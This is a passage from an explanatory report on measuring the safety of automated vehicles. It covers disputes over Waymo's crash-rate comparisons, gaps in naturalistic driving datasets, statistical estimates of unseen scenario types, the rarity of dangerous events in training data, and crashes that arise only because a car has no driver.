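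The team also analysed 3.2 million miles of continuous recordings, which at the same crash rate would contain only three or four crashes. It used the recordings to measure ordinary driving instead, including speed, following distance, braking and how well trucks kept to their lane. A developer of automated trucks can compare its vehicles with these measures after a few thousand miles, long before it has enough crashes to compare crash rates.

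### Disputes over the comparisons

Counting every contact instead of only police-reported crashes can reverse the result. Teoh and colleagues' data include 372 driverless Waymo crashes of any severity, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the human rate of police-reported crashes. Counting only the 64 police-reportable crashes puts Waymo's rate 68% below the human one. Waymo objects that the first comparison mixes two definitions of a crash, and says that 41% of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. There is no reliable human rate for contacts this light. The closest available is the ride-hail rate of 64.9 per million miles, which would make Waymo's rate far lower than the human one, but it comes from one city and an earlier period.

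The reasonable-person test has its own weakness, because it relies on crash accounts written by the operators. Jang found that in 46% of the crashes in which a police agency was named, the language model chose the label "not reportable" and the account did not mention the police. Teoh and colleagues also found signs of police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable. If that share applies to Waymo's driverless crashes, counting those crashes as reportable would add about 49 and raise the rate to 2.3 per million miles, which is still 44% below the human rate.

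NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, but not the miles those vehicles drive. Several companies may report the same crash, so Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. Since June 2025 the order has set higher damage thresholds, which bring it closer to police reporting practice but mean that counts of minor crashes from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

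Towing is a misleading sign of severity in these reports because operators tow cars that cannot resume driving autonomously, even after light damage. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. If any tow counts as severe, reversing collisions appear ten times as common among driverless crashes as among human ones. The difference disappears when only tows of the other vehicle are counted.

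Empty cars account for part of the lower injury rates. Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 reportable crashes had nobody inside. A smaller share of driverless crashes than of human crashes injure someone, and Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash and that airbags deploy even in empty cars. The reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment is also 82%, so empty seats cannot explain most of Waymo's result.

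Differences in roads and weather are harder to account for. Waymo and Teoh's team both exclude freeways from the human data, but neither has mileage by speed limit, weather or time of day. Almost half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so its cars may have driven on slower streets than people do. On the other hand, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, and crash rates are generally higher late at night. Snow is missing from both the Waymo and the human data because Waymo's five cities get very little.

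Freeways will need their own benchmarks. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues found that human drivers' injury-crash rates on freeways ranged from 0.7 per million miles in Phoenix to 2.4 in Atlanta, so a national average would be a poor standard for either city.

The mileage figures for human drivers are also uncertain. In the San Francisco area, police-reported crashes fell by 4% between 2023 and 2024 while official mileage rose by 29%, so the human crash rate appeared to drop by a quarter. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in state reporting, but found that the discrepancy made little difference to their overall result.

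Companies wrote or paid for much of this research. Google commissioned the 2016 study, General Motors and Cruise supported the ride-hail benchmark, and Waymo's staff wrote most of the papers on Waymo. Waymo answers that it uses public crash reports and publishes the identifiers, mileage and benchmark data so that others can repeat the calculation. Teoh and colleagues analyzed the crashes themselves and reached a similar conclusion, but still had to use Waymo's mileage. They recommend that NHTSA require every operator to report its miles by month and place.

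Even a perfectly matched benchmark includes human drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues consider this a legitimate standard but add that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo also compares its software in simulation with an attentive, sober driver. Nobody can calculate a crash rate per mile for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

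## Rare and serious situations that the data miss

Few automated vehicles have driven far enough for a direct comparison with human crash rates, so most developers still depend on tests in simulated traffic. The simulations contain only the manoeuvres that somebody recorded or thought to add. Statisticians can estimate how much a set of recordings has missed and how much more driving would be needed to find the rest, but they cannot learn from the recordings what the missing situations are or how a vehicle would cope with them.

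Removing uneventful driving creates a different gap, because an automated car can fail when nothing unusual is happening. The Michigan team supports this point with the figure that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happen in such situations, but the study behind that figure supports a much weaker claim.

### Who and what the recordings leave out

The 100-Car study covered only northern Virginia and greater Washington. Virginia Tech acknowledged that it also had no drivers aged 16 to 17 or over 75, relatively little rural driving, and fewer SUVs and light trucks than the national average. The missing age groups are among the riskiest. In SHRP 2, teenagers had the highest near-crash rate of the age groups compared, and drivers aged 70 and over crashed about six times as often as those aged 35 to 54.

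SHRP 2 recruited drivers aged 16 to 98, but from only one site in each of six states. All of them drove passenger vehicles, so trucks and motorcycles appear in the data only when they came near a participant's vehicle. The National Academies, which published the programme's reports, put the total distance driven at about 50 million miles, while later summaries give 35 million. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, only about half a death would be expected even over the larger distance. The 112 crashes in the highest severity level also include few of some crash types. Of the 98 severe crashes that Knipling and af Wåhlberg compared by type, only about 12 were road departures.

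Crashes with pedestrians are rarer still. Under Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have 93 injury crashes with pedestrians over the fleet's 271.3 million miles, or 0.34 per million miles. At that rate, SHRP 2 would contain about 12 such crashes and the 100-Car study fewer than one. The benchmark comes from large cities, so the true numbers are probably lower. Larger collections of traffic recordings help only partly. Huang and colleagues, who compiled K-Risk from 20 datasets, note that pedestrians darting into the road are under-represented even in a dataset designed to record pedestrians and cyclists in dense city traffic.

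Bad weather is scarce in the data too. Only 13 of the roughly 830 crashes and near-crashes in the 100-Car study happened on snow or ice. For their 2021 motorway simulation, Feng and colleagues kept only daylight driving on dry roads, which excludes wet-road skids and poor visibility.

Traffic also differs between countries. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) points out that German drivers must keep to the right-hand lane of a motorway when they can, while American drivers don't have to. Many European city centres have separate bicycle lanes, whereas in India cars and bicycles mostly share the road. Of K-Risk's six sources of human driving, three are from Germany, two from China and one from the United States.

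Drone footage has the narrowest view. Hauer and colleagues describe data from a single straight 10 km stretch of motorway as too limited to represent motorway driving, and the six highD sites together cover only about 2.5 km. Each vehicle stays in view for about 15 seconds, which is too short to show a driver growing drowsy over several minutes. The footage also misses queues that form beyond the edge of the picture.

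### Why reweighting cannot restore a missing manoeuvre

A simulation that copies recorded frequencies assigns zero probability to any manoeuvre missing from the recordings. Importance sampling cannot correct this, because each likelihood weight is calculated using the natural probability from that same simulation. If the simulation gives wrong-way driving a probability of zero, a test can stage a wrong-way driver a thousand times, but every resulting crash will have a weight of zero and add nothing to the estimated crash rate.

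Importance sampling requires the altered test to include every kind of crash that can occur in the model of natural traffic, but it does not correct for crashes the model leaves out.

Feng and colleagues define "unbiased" as having the same mathematical expectation as the simulated naturalistic driving environment. They add that results in this environment can represent real-world safety because they built it entirely from naturalistic driving data. This last claim holds only as far as the data and the model are complete.

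Suppose a vehicle crashes twice per million miles in the simulated traffic. Real roads also contain a manoeuvre that nobody recorded, which happens once every 100,000 miles and makes the vehicle crash one time in ten. That adds one crash per million miles, so the true rate is 3. A test with a relative half-width of 30% would typically give an interval of about 1.4 to 2.6, which excludes the true rate. Running more tests would narrow the interval around 2.

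A count of zero can also result from a modeller's simplifications. Vehicles in the 2021 motorway simulation could not brake harder than 4 m/s², so none could set off the main SHRP 2 trigger, which fired at 0.65 g (about 6.4 m/s²). Real drivers set it off thousands of times, and it flagged more near-crashes than any other trigger.

Fitting a smooth curve to the data avoids some of these zero probabilities. The Pareto curve that Zhao and colleagues fitted to cut-ins gives some probability to gaps shorter than any in their data. But it covers only cut-ins, so it gives no probability to a car reversing along the motorway. Adding human errors to simulated drivers can produce crashes that no recording contains, but only those caused by errors that the designers listed.

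### Estimating the chance of something new

The Good–Turing rule, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates how likely the next observation is to be of a type not seen before:

chance that the next one is new ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

If engineers sort 10,000 recorded cut-ins into types, and 30 of the types contain only one cut-in each, the chance that the next cut-in belongs to a new type is about 30 ÷ 10,000, or 0.3%. Zhao and colleagues found one closing cut-in every 7.64 miles in Ann Arbor. At that rate, a car would meet a new type roughly every 2,500 miles.

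The rule works because types seen once are types that the sample nearly missed. *Forking* (2026), a paper mainly about overfitting in machine learning, derives it as follows. Let p be the probability of one type. The chance that n observations all miss it and the next one finds it is p × (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it exactly once in n + 1 observations is (n + 1) × p × (1 − p)^n, because it could appear at any of the n + 1 places. Dividing by n + 1 gives the first expression again. Summing over all types shows that the expected number of types seen once in n + 1 observations, divided by n + 1, equals the chance that the last of those observations is of a new type.

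The estimate has four weaknesses in traffic:

- It gives the total probability of the unseen types and not their number. A total of 0.3% could be one type or a thousand.
- It depends on how finely the engineers divide the types. If they treat every small difference in speed as a new type, nearly every cut-in is unique and the estimate approaches 100%.
- It assumes independent observations from the same traffic. Ten thousand cut-ins from one road say little about another road.
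- It does not indicate danger. Most new types may be harmless, while one of them may account for most of the risk.

A type of situation with only one or two examples is also of little use for training or testing. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the rule from situations missing from a dataset to those with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. A system could then decline to act on its own judgement in such situations. The paper applies the idea to sensing devices, so its use for cars has yet to be tested.

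### How much driving reveals the remaining types

An early paper, *How Much Data is Enough?* (2017), proposed a statistical test for how much data is needed to describe ordinary driving and tried it on car following. de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, objected that this approach treats each moment separately and ignores the scenario it belongs to. They measured completeness separately for each type of manoeuvre. For braking, they described each recorded case by a few numbers, estimated the probability distribution of those numbers, and calculated how far the estimate was likely to be from the true distribution. A small expected error means that the data are nearly complete.

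Their approximate formula for the error has two terms:

error ≈ A × h⁴ + B ÷ (n × h^d)

Here n is the number of recorded cases, d is how many numbers describe each case, and h is the amount of smoothing. A depends on the shape of the distribution and B on the smoothing method. More smoothing blurs the distribution and raises the first term, while less smoothing makes the estimate noisy and raises the second. With the best choice of h, the error falls in proportion to n^(−4/(d+4)). Halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much data when two numbers describe each case and 8 times as much when eight do, so detailed descriptions of traffic need far more recordings.

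This error is an average over the whole distribution, so common cases dominate it. A dataset can have a low error and still give a poor estimate of rare, violent braking. De Gelder and colleagues say that studying near-accidents may need more data than studying normal driving, and they left the completeness of whole scenarios to later work.

Hauer and colleagues tackled the question of missing scenario types directly. They treated it as the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of picture cards. Their procedure has four steps:

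1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and calculate the share of each.
2. Add one imaginary, undiscovered type with a chosen probability, and shrink the other shares to make room for it.
3. Simulate random draws until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws that completes the set in 95% of the repetitions.

If the real dataset is larger than this number and no new type has turned up, engineers can be 95% confident that it includes every type at least as common as the imaginary one.

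When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the known ones, the answer is about 3 ÷ probability, the same calculation that Kalra and Paddock used for driving without a death. The last column of the table assumes that each sample is a cut-in and that a cut-in happens every 7.64 miles.

| Frequency of the missing type | Samples needed for 95% confidence | Miles of driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 23,000 |
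| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 230,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 23 million |

Rarer types of cut-in still matter. A type that makes up 1 in 100,000 cut-ins occurs once every 764,000 miles. A vehicle that crashed every time it met one would have 1.3 extra crashes per million miles, compared with 3.3 police-reported crash involvements per million miles for human drivers.

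Hauer and colleagues concluded that the number of known types hardly affects the result. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, found otherwise. They used a neural network to group three-second scenes from highD into 64, 128 or 253 categories, then ran the coupon calculation for each grouping:

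| Categories | Samples needed, missing type 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The two results are compatible because the number of samples needed depends on the rarest category, whether that category is known or hypothetical. Roßberg and colleagues had 9,841 training scenes. A category with only one of those scenes has a share of 1 in 9,841, and collecting it again with 95% confidence takes about 29,500 draws, close to the figure for 128 categories. Dividing the scenes into more categories probably created a few this small. Hauer and colleagues saw the same effect in an invented city dataset with many very rare types, which needed 46,007 samples even when the missing type was as common as 1 in 1,000.

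The finer catalogues fail the test at every level because they need at least three times as many scenes as the researchers had. The 64-category catalogue passes at 1 in 1,000, partly because it merges scenes that differ. Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the right number of categories. Their network also assigns every scene to its nearest category, so it would put a new kind of scene into an existing one. The researchers balanced the data so that staying in lane, changing left and changing right each made up about a third of the scenes, so the category shares don't match those of real traffic.

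A catalogue can also pass the coupon test while new types keep appearing. Suppose traffic includes 100 rare types, each making up 1 in 100,000 scenarios. A dataset of 50,000 scenarios would contain only about 39 of them, yet it would pass the test for any single type as common as 1 in 10,000. The Good–Turing estimate would show the shortfall. About 30 of the types would appear exactly once, and 30 out of 50,000 gives a 0.06% chance that the next scenario is a new type.

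Other researchers measure coverage against a list drawn up in advance. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) divides the number of scenario classes observed on test drives by the number possible under a designer's scheme, and lists the missing classes. Combinations of conditions quickly become rare. If rain, darkness and a pedestrian on the road occur independently in 5%, 20% and 1% of scenarios, all three occur together in 1 of 10,000. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from highD and reached 100% coverage under certain conditions. That figure applies to the chosen categories and recordings, and the paper leaves the completeness of the driving data to future work.

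None of these methods can make up for recording in places where the relevant situations do not occur. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found in mountains.

### The curse of rarity

The rarity of dangerous events also makes it hard for a neural network to learn from them, even when the data contain some. Feng's team had met this problem in training simulated drivers to cause crashes, and Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that it affects other deep learning tasks too. They attribute it to two facts in combination: dangerous situations are rare, and they can arise from a huge number of variables, such as weather, road layout and other people's behaviour. This combination, they say, matters more than the shape of the distribution, which is what the usual description, a "long tail" of unusual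 situations, emphasises.

Liu and Feng's theorem generalises the earlier result about deleting uncritical steps. If a share s of the data is informative, the variance of each training step is at least 1 ÷ s times as large with all the data as with the informative part alone. For events that make up a millionth of the data, the factor is at least a million. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential, but they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, so the variance rises in inverse proportion to how often the event happens.

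As a vehicle gets safer, its failures become rarer, and each further improvement needs more data. This problem affects several parts of an automated car, including perception. According to Liu and Feng, common examples in perception often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios of less than a thousand to one. One misclassified video frame may be harmless, but several in a row can cause a crash, and such a sequence is much rarer than a single error.

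The theorem assumes that the uneventful data contribute nothing, on average, to what the network learns. This assumption fits a network that learns when to stage a dangerous manoeuvre, since most moments offer no chance of a crash. It fits perception less well, because a network learns what pedestrians look like largely from ordinary scenes. Liu and Feng say that the right division between rare and normal data varies by task and needs more research. Selecting rare examples also cannot help with a situation that never appears in the data.

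Liu and Feng propose three kinds of remedy that can be combined. One is to make better use of rare data, by training only on the critical moments, generating artificial examples or collecting more real ones. Tesla has proposed "shadow mode", in which software compares its own decisions with the driver's to find cases worth keeping, though Liu and Feng found no published details. K-Risk, a later effort of this kind, yielded only 1,036 extreme events from 20 datasets. Researchers have also used simulated human errors and generated crashes, which provide more examples but depend on their designers' assumptions.

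Another remedy is to build systems that need fewer examples. Liu and Feng note that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours because they bring general knowledge to the task. They suggest that models trained on large amounts of text and images could supply some of this knowledge, although such models can also invent things. The third remedy is to meet fewer dangerous situations, for example by driving defensively or by using roadside sensors to see around corners. Data from these sensors can make decisions worse if it arrives late.

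### Do failures begin in routine driving?

Every method for concentrating on dangerous moments assumes that somebody can recognise them in advance. Liu and colleagues object that modern driving software can fail during routine driving without an obvious cause. They claim that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened with no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They cite *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), which compares 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones in California.

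The 90% figure seems to follow from two percentages in Abdel-Aty and Ding, though their text does not state it. The next table shows those two percentages alongside the corresponding ones for human drivers.

| Share of crashes | Automated vehicles | Human-driven vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| At roadworks or the scene of an earlier incident | 5% | 1.3% |
| With inattention or poor driving | 1.8% | 19.8% |
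| Neither, if the two never overlap | 93% | 79% |
| In rain | 11% | 5% |
| Hit from behind by another vehicle | 39% | 45% |

The 93% is a share of crashes and isn't compared with a baseline of ordinary driving. Nearly all driving happens away from roadworks and accident scenes, so most crashes would happen away from them even if they were very dangerous. Most human crashes fall into the same category. The difference between 93% and 79% comes entirely from inattention and poor driving, which describe human drivers and hardly apply to software.

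"Nothing unusual" also means only that neither of these two conditions was recorded. If rain counts as unusual, the automated share drops to about 82%. A crash involving a car that cuts in sharply or a pedestrian who steps off the kerb would still be in the "nothing unusual" group unless the report attributed it to poor driving. Filters and altered traffic are designed to find these situations.

The sample also mixes different kinds of vehicle. Of the 2,100 crashes, 1,001 involved driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. The other 1,099 involved cars designed to drive themselves, though a person was sometimes driving. In 67 crashes, one of these cars ran into the vehicle ahead, and a person was in control in 72% of those crashes.

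The figure therefore shows that most recorded crashes lacked two particular warning signs, not that automated cars usually fail in uneventful traffic. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* has a similar limit. Crashes involving partly automated cars were more likely than other crashes to happen on straight roads without junctions, but the paper notes that drivers may use the systems more on such roads.

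The objection holds whatever the percentage, because a filter can discard scenes in which the tested software makes a mistake. Autoware stopped to give way to a car that had a red light, and a filter for short times to collision (TTC) would have discarded that scene as safe. Simulating whole trips answers part of the objection. Feng and colleagues' finished test still runs the uneventful seconds of each trip, so a car that brakes for no reason in light traffic can cause a crash in the test.

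The altered traffic, however, makes a situation more common only if it would endanger the stand-in for the vehicle under test, so an unexpected fault appears about as often as it would on the road. The 25 km tests needed about 1,800 trips, or 28,000 miles. A fault that caused one crash per million miles in ordinary traffic would have less than a 3% chance of appearing in that distance. Testing whole trips therefore exposes frequent faults like Autoware's but would usually miss the rare faults of a much safer car.

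These tests also do not reveal faulty perception, such as mistaking a shadow for an obstacle, because the simulator supplies the positions of other road users.

### Events that automated cars create

Recordings of human drivers also lack situations that arise because a car has no driver, including some caused by what other people expect the car to do. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 analysis of early Californian accident reports, covers 12 crashes, all at low speed near junctions. The automated car was at fault in one, because it wrongly predicted that another vehicle would give way. The analysis suggests that in most of the others, the other driver had expected the automated car to behave differently. Training simulated drivers only on encounters between people leaves out how people respond to such a car.

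Several unlikely events can combine, as they did in a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over to the side of the road. A human driver who knew that someone was under the car would be very unlikely to drive on, so recordings of human driving could have supplied, at best, the first collision.

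Tests could miss the dragging even if they included everything before it. In the Michigan team's whole-trip test, each run ends when the vehicle crashes, so it would record the taxi hitting the pedestrian but not what followed. Crash rates also leave out the dragging, since they count the event once, whatever the car does afterwards. Finding this fault requires simulating what happens after an impact and checking whether the car detects a person underneath it.

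Good–Turing cannot estimate how many such situations remain. Applied to human driving, it gives the chance of a new type of human event, but an automated car's behaviour comes from its software and can change with each update. Recordings of automated cars are the better source, but public ones are limited. Fourteen of K-Risk's 20 sources contain automated vehicles, yet they supplied only 2,570 of its 31,398 events, and at least seven of the 14 record adaptive cruise control rather than cars that drive themselves.
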